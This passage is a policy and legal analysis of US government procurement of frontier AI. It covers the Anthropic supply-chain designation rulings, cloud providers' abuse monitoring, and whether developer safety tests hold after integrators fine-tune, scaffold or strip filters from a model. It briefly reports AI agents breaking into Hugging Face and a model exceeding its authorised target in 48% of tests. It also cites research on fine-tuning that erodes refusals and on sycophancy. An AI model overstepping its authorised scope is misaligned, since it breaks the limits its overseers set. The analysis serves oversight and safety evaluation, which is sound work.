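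The court said that the Pentagon was free to choose a vendor other than Anthropic, and suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with a risky subcontractor. One rule it cited bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies that the government has debarred. But that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, so it might not have kept a standard copy of Claude out of an integrator's product.

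On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even if it intended no harm. The majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements.

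Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The California court had treated what seem to be the same episodes as minor. It found that Anthropic had resolved the CDC's problem and that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge in Washington thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

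| | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force for Pentagon contracts; rehearing request pending |

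Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

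The same reseller could lawfully sell Claude to a civilian agency but be barred from supplying it under a Pentagon contract. Lawyers give contractors slightly different advice about what the surviving designation requires. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that a contractor has no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude. A contractor that built its product on a cloud service with many models may have some trouble finding every use.

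### Why the ban reached further than the policy

Anthropic's usage limits depended on agreements with the companies that delivered Claude. The court called the limits purely contractual for the Pentagon's work, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used its model. If a partner had failed to pass the limits on, or a military user had ignored them, Anthropic might not have known.

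The court did not find that this had happened. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. Whether that broke the rule on lethal autonomous warfare would depend largely on what people did with the proposals, which Anthropic would probably have had to learn from Palantir or the Pentagon.

An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor that supported the Pentagon about Claude's use in an operation. Michael then cited the question in his risk memo as evidence of Anthropic's hostility, and added that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use. A developer that takes its policy seriously has to ask someone such questions, but other developers may now be more reluctant to.

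The government addressed its ban directly to the agencies and contractors that were buying Claude, so it didn't depend on anyone passing it along. The government controls the agencies and has its own contracts with the contractors. GSA could remove the model from a shared platform without consulting Anthropic, and the State Department could tell its prime contractors to drop a supplier. The ban affected every route to the model, whether the agency had bought it from Anthropic, a reseller or an integrator.

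The ban also disrupted civilian work unrelated to autonomous weapons, and a court later found most of the ban unlawful.

An agency can refuse to buy an untested model without a supply-chain designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling might let the Pentagon also exclude such a model from its contractors' products. At the oral argument, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every frontier model. The Pentagon could use a power this broad to demand safety tests as easily as to demand fewer safeguards, and the defense secretary would decide which demand a developer faced.

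### Tillipman's critique and the Pentagon's answer

Tillipman calls the wider practice "regulation by contract". She mainly objects that negotiated deals are a poor way to decide questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, because they lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. She gives the example of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which the company negotiated in a few days and announced within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic.

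OpenAI's disclosed terms allow any lawful use and define the limits by existing laws and Pentagon policies, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an amendment on social media saying the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. She also objects to a chief executive rewriting important terms on military surveillance in social media posts.

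Tillipman's other concern is enforcement. Under an ordinary FAR contract, a company that thinks the government has gone beyond the agreed uses must usually keep performing and seek money later. The company may be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the use has happened. Controls that the developer runs might prevent the use, and OpenAI says it has kept some. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but Hegseth's memo treats them as possible obstacles to lawful use.

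The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law, not a company's private policy, should set the limits on military power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying a mission-critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

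This answer is stronger when an agency buys through a supply chain, because the agency may depend on several developers whose policies it has never seen, and each can revise its policy without asking. Officials can't plan around a restriction in the terms of an integrator's cloud account. An agency that needs a particular use can reasonably insist on a clear right to that use before it buys.

But this is an argument for choosing a different supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, not for barring Anthropic from unrelated work. An "any lawful use" term also gives little protection where the law is unclear, because the agency that wants to use the model is usually the first to decide what is lawful. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions rather than developers, which seems right, though agencies will keep signing contracts in the meantime.

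A could ask for both an "any lawful use" term and a safety condition, because the term governs what A may do with the model and the condition governs how D tests it before release. The Pentagon may not want to, since Hegseth's memo says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

Usage policies can also contain information about safety. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. If D forbids a use because its tests showed the model does it badly, overriding the policy doesn't make the model any better at it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so they might discover such a weakness themselves. An agency buying document-review software would probably have to ask D why it made the rule.

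## What can a developer see of government use on someone else's cloud?

What a developer sees depends on who operates the servers that run its model, which may not be the company that bills the customer. On Amazon Bedrock, and for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, the cloud provider runs the model and doesn't pass prompts or answers to the developer. But when a customer buys Claude through the same Azure account, Anthropic runs the service. Google Cloud is somewhere between these two arrangements.

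This affects safety conditions because a developer's safety framework includes work that it must do after release. Developer D can test a model before anyone uses it, but it can't monitor for misuse on servers it has no access to.

### Amazon Bedrock

Suppose the document-review product runs on Bedrock, so AWS is Cloud Provider C. D delivers the finished model to AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS then copies the developer's software into a "Model Deployment Account". There is one such account per developer in each region. The model's weights presumably go there too. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers have no access to them or to Bedrock's logs.

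When an official uploads a file, Integrator I's product sends the text to AWS's copy of the model and gets an answer back. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the integrator chooses how much storage to permit: none, storage by AWS, or storage with possible human review by AWS. Some models have a minimum setting, and Bedrock rejects the request if the integrator permits less. Claude Opus 4.8 has no minimum, and AWS stores nothing even if the integrator permits storage. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require the human-review setting, and AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days.

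A November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the review. For Fable 5 and 5.1, automated tools examine all stored traffic, and AWS staff may read whatever a classifier (a program that scores text for signs of misuse) flags. For OpenAI's models, except a few open-weight ones, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for automated analysis. AWS shares none of this text with either developer.

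If AWS suspects a violation, it may email questions to the address on the account. In the example, that address belongs to integrator I, so Agency A and developer D may never hear about it.

These arrangements change quickly, so an agency's check can be out of date within months. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, choosing that setting no longer shared anything, though AWS still offered it under the label "legacy".

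### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, which has no connection to services that OpenAI operates. Filters check each prompt and answer for harmful content. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse and may select a sample of the customer's prompts for review, first by automated tools and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. OpenAI doesn't receive the text. A customer can apply to have storage and human review switched off, although automated review may continue.

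Claude works differently on the same platform, Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Azure's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service in both. Under the Azure option, prompts and answers stay on Azure, including flagged content that Anthropic may review. Anthropic keeps classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data on its own systems outside Azure. Microsoft likewise describes Anthropic as the data processor.

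If integrator I used Claude this way for agency A's order, Anthropic would handle Government Data and would probably count as a subcontractor under GSA's clause, even though Microsoft billed the integrator. If the integrator used an OpenAI model from the same catalogue instead, OpenAI would probably have no duties under the clause.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions that an agency could easily confuse. It says the "Google managed" version keeps data processing within Google Cloud's boundary. The "Anthropic managed" version gives customers Anthropic's own platform with Google's sign-in and billing.

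For the most capable outside models, including Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Google employees may assess flagged prompts. In August, Google Cloud wrote that Google ran automated tools on the logs, but by November it wrote that "Google and Model Providers" did. It's unclear whether the developers' tools send anything back to the developers. Customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, must agree to share the data with Anthropic.

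Customers accept this monitoring through Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. A reseller that supplies one of these models to a customer outside Google's standard terms must put equivalent duties into that customer's contract. The contract must also give Google third-party beneficiary rights, so that Google can enforce it without having signed it. A would need a similar clause in the licence between C and D, but this one protects the cloud provider. Google can insist on it because the reseller can't get the model otherwise.

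### Government regions and classified networks

Government versions of these services may have less monitoring. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that not all of its abuse monitoring was switched on for OpenAI's models in Azure Government, its cloud for government customers. Automatic content filters stayed on, but customers were responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and limit misuse. Microsoft left this statement out of a newer page in April 2026, so the division of responsibility may have changed. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* announces that Azure Government now offers three GPT-5.6 models, which are far more capable than those listed on the 2025 page.

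AWS sets Bedrock's retention rules by region and describes no separate rule for GovCloud. The providers don't seem to publish a comparable account of who reviews prompts on classified networks.

| Route | Who runs the model and who reviews suspected abuse | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS runs it and stores no prompts or answers | No prompts or answers |
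| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS runs them, stores all traffic for up to 30 days and may have staff review it | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | AWS runs them and analyses flagged traffic automatically | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft runs them and reviews a sample of suspicious use | No prompts or answers |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic does both | Its systems process all traffic, and it can review flagged content |
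| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google runs them; Google staff and automated tools review use | Prompts and answers shared for abuse monitoring |
| GPT Astra on Google Cloud | Google runs it; Google staff and automated tools review use | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models in Azure Government (2025 terms) | Microsoft runs them, with much of the monitoring left to the customer | No sign that it sees prompts or answers |
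| Claude on classified military networks | The Pentagon and its suppliers | No direct view, according to the California court |

### Duties that nobody can perform

Cloud providers publish shared-responsibility models, which divide security duties between the provider and its customer. Under AWS's model, AWS protects the infrastructure, and the customer looks after its own content and settings. Google Cloud (2025) bases its AI security guidance on a shared-responsibility model. This works well for ordinary cloud computing because each side is responsible for what it controls. But AWS divides duties only between itself and the customer, and a frontier model's behaviour depends largely on D, which is neither.

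The "customer" in these documents is also whoever holds the account. In the example, the customer is the small software company, I, not the agency whose officials type the prompts.

AWS and Google Cloud both leave some misuse monitoring to the customer. AWS makes customers responsible for what their users enter, and suggests that they add checks on inputs and watch for changes in how people use the application. Google Cloud tells Claude customers to switch on 30-day logging to track misuse. If an integrator controls the account, it can switch on a log, but the agency may not let the integrator read it, since it would contain the agency's documents. The agency knows which officials have a reason to ask about nerve agents, but doesn't control the account. The integrator and the agency would have to agree on a procedure, and neither cloud company's guidance requires one.

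It is less clear who has to update the safeguards. Suppose D finds a phrasing that reliably gets its model to write malicious software. On Bedrock, D can't enter the account to fix AWS's copy, so it has to deliver a corrected version or ask AWS to adjust its filters. Integrator I may then have to move its product to the new version. None of the providers' pages described here sets a deadline for these steps or makes anyone responsible for completing them.

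The customer, I, is badly placed to test the model's behaviour. It can check whether its product misreads tables, but it probably employs nobody who could judge whether the model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Microsoft runs one relevant check, evaluating fine-tuned OpenAI models for harmful responses before customers can deploy them. This protects I, but Microsoft logs only whether the model may be deployed, so A has no result to examine.

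An agency could assign these duties in its order, at least between itself and the prime contractor. For example, Agency A could keep the misuse log itself and require Reseller R to get safeguard updates installed within a set number of days of their release. D would not have to sign either term, but R could meet the deadline only if C offered the update in time.

### Safety commitments that rely on watching use

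The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that can keep malicious users from exploiting a highly capable model, along with training the model to refuse and restricting access to trusted users. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses the use of models on other companies' clouds. Anthropic committed to documenting how models that needed its stronger safeguards would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different protections.

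Anthropic has a more specific policy for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it required their prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days for its safety work, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says these policies "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds. They did on Bedrock because AWS enforced them with a setting that blocks the request if the customer doesn't agree. A developer can therefore impose a condition on a customer it has never dealt with, but an agency that wants to impose one on a developer needs the agreement of every company in the chain.

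After customers objected, Anthropic was backing away from the retention requirement for business customers by September, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). AWS now does the reviewing on Bedrock, and eligible customers can avoid retention altogether until the end of 2026.

Some parts of a safety framework work as well on Bedrock as on the developer's own service. Testing before release doesn't require seeing anyone's prompts, and refusals that D trained into the model go wherever the weights go. Automated screening also works if C runs a good classifier, but D must then rely on C to choose the threshold and act on alarms.

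Enforcement against individual users works less well. If C finds that one official is misusing the model, it can suspend only I's account, which might cut off every agency using I's product. An attacker who spreads the work across several services is also hard to follow, because each provider sees only its own part. D, whose model all those services use, may see none of the work.

D learns from misuse on its own service and can use those lessons to improve the version it sends to AWS. The lessons probably cover most common ways of tricking a model. They won't help much with failures that happen only in government work, such as misjudging intelligence reports or answering differently when the documents are about weapons.

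Even a developer that runs its own cloud may choose not to review how customers use its model. Google logs use of Gemini 4 Argon's "Cyber Permissive" version, but the service's terms give it no right to have people review those logs if the customer has a master agreement with Google Cloud. Large customers with negotiated contracts are the most likely to have such an agreement, and agencies may well be among them.

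### What did Anthropic know about Claude in Palantir's products?

The best evidence is the California court's finding that Anthropic could not directly see military use. Anthropic had taken this position itself, and it helped the company's case, but the government changed its argument after seeing the evidence.

Evidence about particular operations is weaker. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the Maduro operation relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic said publicly that it couldn't comment on whether Claude was used in any specific operation. Emil Michael is the named source for the claim that an Anthropic executive questioned a supplier, but he was negotiating against the company when he made it.

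If the executive did ask, that suggests Anthropic had no logs to consult. Nothing public seems to establish what the supplier answered. Amodei later told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the operation, so Anthropic had heard about it by then, but his statement doesn't show how Anthropic found out or whether it knew what Claude had done.

So Anthropic could ask its partners about military use, but apparently couldn't check their answers. If a safety condition had required Anthropic to monitor this use, it would have needed the Pentagon's help to comply.

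### The case for keeping the developer out

An agency has good reasons to prefer this arrangement. Prompts can reveal which company an agency is investigating or which foreign official it is writing about, even if no single document is secret. If D stored the prompts of every agency that used its model, a foreign intelligence service would try hard to break into D's systems. D's employees would also learn things about the government that most officials aren't allowed to know.

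The Pentagon has a further reason not to share data, since a developer that could see military operations could use that information to enforce its usage policy. Businesses also object to sharing, for ordinary confidentiality reasons. Anthropic had to rework its retention policy because banks and hospitals didn't want to send it their data.

Government users are also less likely than anonymous customers to be criminals, so watching them closely may prevent relatively little misuse. This argument is weaker than the one about secrecy, because attackers steal official accounts and some employees abuse their access. But an agency can look for both problems without involving the developer.

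On balance, agencies seem right to keep the text of their prompts from developers. D mostly loses knowledge of how its model fails in use, and it could get some of that from counts and short descriptions.

### Reporting counts instead of prompts

AWS wrote in an early June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it might compile classifier metrics and share them with developers, but not the prompts or outputs. The November version no longer mentions sharing metrics. AWS may have stopped sharing them, or may only have stopped describing the practice.

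Anthropic is building a similar system with the cloud providers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it looks for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. More than 100 customers, including some in the public sector, helped develop it. Anthropic plans to support Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, and customers can choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. For a government user, the hard question is what the system would report to Anthropic.

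GSA's clause limits what a developer can see, because a report to Anthropic could count as "Government Usage Context". The clause uses this term for records of government use that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, this includes records that support inferences about an agency's workloads, priorities or methods. FedScoop notes that the test resembles one Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

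The definition covers records "in the aggregate", so adding them up doesn't automatically take them outside it. Suppose C tells D that A's account produced 60 alarms about one pathogen in a week. The report contains no prompt text, but a reader could guess that A is investigating something. If C instead reports that its classifiers raised 900 biological alarms last quarter across all its customers, public and private, nobody could infer much about A. The second report is probably outside the definition, and D could still use it to see whether misuse was rising.

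The same test could affect records that developers already keep. Anthropic stores identifiers and usage data outside Azure. If it could link them to an agency, they might show when that agency was unusually busy. Whether the definition covers such data probably depends on how detailed it is and whether it names the account.

D couldn't work out how to fix anything from counts alone. C's reviewers could add a short description of how a safeguard failed, replacing the official's prompt with an invented example and leaving out the agency and the date. They would need enough expertise to recognise a new kind of failure, and C would have to be willing to pay for their time. The clause lets service providers use Government Data only as needed for the contract, and D's safety research may not qualify. A could reduce that doubt by expressly authorising these reports in its order.

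Pooling works much less well on a classified network. With only a few users, even a total can reveal what one of them is doing, and the invented example might be classified too. The Pentagon would have to do most of the monitoring there itself and decide which failures D's cleared staff could hear about.

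## Does the developer's safety testing still hold after an integrator changes the system?

Developer D tested a model, but Agency A uses a product that Integrator I has built around that model with its own instructions, documents, software and perhaps further training. If D found that the model can do something dangerous, the product probably can too. But a finding that the model refuses harmful requests may not hold for the product, and a finding that it lacks a dangerous capability can turn out to be wrong once someone gives the model better tools.

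The agency could have a signed promise from the developer itself and still know little about the document-review software its officials use. The integrator can test its own product, but it can't carry out the developer's safety framework for the developer.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. D trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and further training on something else can accidentally weaken those refusals. It can also add knowledge or skills that D's tests never covered. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed the effect on refusals, and several newer experiments measure it in medical models.

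*SafeTune* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. After this training, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a standard test set, and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, another test set. Its score on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only the model's medical performance would have missed the drop in refusals.

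The size of the effect is hard to predict. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with two medical versions of it. The rate of unsafe responses was 1.6% for the original model, 61.2% for the UltraMedical version and 4.8% for the other. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which uses a different test, reports that UltraMedical training consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. An integrator's model could therefore pass or fail depending on which test the integrator chose.

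Larger models don't necessarily lose less safety when they are fine-tuned. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language benchmark, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.40 to 4.85. Both are far smaller than a frontier model, and D's model might hold up better. A cloud provider may also test the fine-tuned model before a customer can use it, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models.

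The outcome can also change each time the integrator repeats the training. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine language models with four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times. Runs of the same combination differed only in random choices, such as the order of the examples. For one combination, most of the resulting detectors of false answers scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one run in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The experiment measured accuracy, not safety, but if refusals vary in a similar way, a test of the version the integrator trained in January is weak evidence about the one it trains in April.

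### System prompts and retrieved documents

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the integrator puts before every request, for example that the model is assisting authorised reviewers at a federal agency. The weights stay the same, but the model may now answer a question that it would have refused from an anonymous user. It may also refuse more if the integrator tells it to discuss only the uploaded file.

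Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This can change what the model is able to do, because the passages may contain technical information it never learned in training.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieved documents. It found that retrieval can make a model less safe, and that even a safe model given only safe documents can produce an unsafe answer. The methods it tried for provoking bad behaviour also worked less well on the models with retrieval, so if the developer gave the integrator its usual tests, they might miss some of the problems in the integrator's product.

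There is less evidence on the effect of system prompts alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier work in which system prompts affected the behaviour of AI agents as much as the underlying model did.

### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into a working system, for example by giving it tools and memory or by letting it retry after a mistake. This software can affect how safely the model behaves and what it can do.

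Gringras tested how scaffolding affects the behaviour of six leading models, using the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered questions directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, producing 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each.

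The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points on average. At least some of the drop looks like a measurement effect, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and models score differently without them. The change in score also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

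This matters for I because a document-review product has an obvious reason to split long files in much the same way. Gringras didn't test for severe risks such as help with weapons, so the size of the effect there is unknown. (Opus 4.6 also helped to build the testing software, so it would be good to have someone else repeat the experiment.)

Changing the software around a model can change its measured capability, as recent results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another.

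The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the second. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the second harness.

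These scores show how badly a test can underestimate a model, although they measure puzzle-solving rather than danger, and ARC Prize itself describes the benchmark as tightly bounded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point in July about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes scaffolding software, claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, though it has an interest in the result and ran the test itself.

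The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses (the software surrounding each model). An agency could make the same mistake if it compared two developers' safety reports without checking which harness each one used.

### Removed or replaced safeguards

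Some safeguards work outside the model, such as filters that screen prompts and answers. An integrator might loosen a filter because it blocks legitimate documents about crime, or replace it with a cheaper one. The product can also lose a safeguard without the integrator choosing to remove it, since a cloud provider's government region may have less monitoring than its commercial one.

Removing a filter lets more of the model's output reach the user but gives the model no new skills. A refusal that D measured with the filter on may have come from the filter, in which case it would disappear when the filter is removed.

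There is little direct evidence on how much difference these safeguards make. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are OpenAI's claims about its own products, and they don't show how much the safeguards would have reduced the 48%, because they don't compare the same model with and without safeguards.

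For any test result the developer publishes, the agency should ask whether the developer ran the test with the safeguards on. If it did, and the integrator's product lacks those safeguards, the result doesn't apply to that product.

### Which findings carry over?

Suppose a developer reports that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The integrator's prompts may make the model less likely to do this, and a filter may block the attempt, but the model can probably still do it. The agency should assume that the capability is present unless someone shows otherwise. Heavy-handed changes to the weights can destroy abilities (an uncalibrated repair in *SafeTune* cut the model's medical score to 20.7%), but the integrator would be unlikely to sell a model damaged in this way.

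A reported 95% refusal rate for harmful requests is much less likely to hold, because any of the changes above could alter it. The developer's test still gives the integrator a baseline to compare its own product against.

If D reports that it looked for a dangerous capability and didn't find one, the value of that result depends on how hard D tried. D probably knows how to get the best out of its own model, and a small integrator is unlikely to do better on its first attempt. But other people keep inventing better scaffolding, so D's negative result becomes less reliable over time, even if the model on Cloud Provider C's servers stays the same.

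| What I changed | D found a dangerous capability | D found that the model refuses harmful requests | D found no dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Probably still true | May be false | Doubtful if the training data covers a dangerous subject |
| System prompt or retrieved documents | Still true | May be false | Doubtful if the documents supply missing knowledge |
| Tools or scaffolding | Still true | May be false | Doubtful |
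| Safeguards outside the model | Still true | May be false if D tested with them on | Still true if D tested with them off |

### The EU's rule for companies that modify models

The European Union's AI Act places a developer's duties on the "provider" of a model, but doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

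The Commission uses computing power as a practical test. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed number instead. That number is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

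A company that crosses this threshold with an ordinary model has to document only its own modification. With a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of such a large change. This seems to leave the developer responsible for anticipating the effects of smaller changes.

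The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). None of this binds the integrator when it sells to a US agency, but the agency could use the same approach in its order.

An advantage of the compute rule is that a company can usually tell whether it counts as a provider without testing the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares thousands of small companies the paperwork required of developers.

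As a trigger for retesting, though, it would miss most of what A cares about. Training the medical model in *SafeTune* cut refusals by almost 30 points. That training would have used about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per consultation, three passes through the consultations, and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Even the lower of the EU's two fallback thresholds, about 3.3 × 10²², is nearly 80,000 times higher.

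The rule does not cover scaffolding at all, because scaffolding involves no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference, the computing a model does when it answers. Nobody would have had to report a switch between ARC Prize's two harnesses.

A separate EU rule covers changes to finished AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a company takes on a provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

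CERRE, a think tank whose series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, examines some hard cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In one, a vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In another, a hospital links several AI systems, and an update to one disrupts the others, which nobody has changed. The paper also considers general-purpose systems that gain the ability to use tools and plan. The rule fits these systems badly because it compares a modified system with an assessed original, and they usually have no such assessment.

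Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, sort modifications by type instead. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they treat system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards as substantial. This approach is closer to what an agency needs than a compute threshold, but An and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether retrieval is harmless. Companies could also choose a method because it counts as insubstantial. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that steers a model with prompts rather than fine-tuning, even where the effect is the same.

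One part of the EU system could help integrator I immediately. Developers must provide documentation of their model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a company building an agent must obtain this documentation and take those limitations into account. If D sells its model in Europe, it should already have written the documentation, and the integrator could ask for a copy.

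### Who should retest, and when?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes two ways to judge whether an altered model has become a new one: measuring its behaviour directly, or relying on proxies such as the amount of computing or data used for the change. It warns that thresholds are hard to set. An agency could use both methods, running a quick test when a proxy reaches its threshold and a more extensive one if the result is bad.

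The integrator is the natural party to test refusals because it has the finished product. It could run a fixed set of harmful requests through the developer's original model and its own product, and compare the results. It should do this after any fine-tuning, including a routine repeat of earlier training, and after any change to the filters. A new system prompt or collection of documents justifies a shorter version of the test. If the cloud provider moves the product to a new version of the developer's model, the integrator should treat the old results as out of date.

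Tests for severe risks need expertise that the integrator probably lacks, so the developer or a specialist evaluator would have to run them. Two changes seem serious enough to justify such tests. The first is fine-tuning on specialist material about weapons, pathogens or breaking into networks. The second is adding a tool that lets the model act without a person approving each step, for example by running code or sending messages from an agency's systems.

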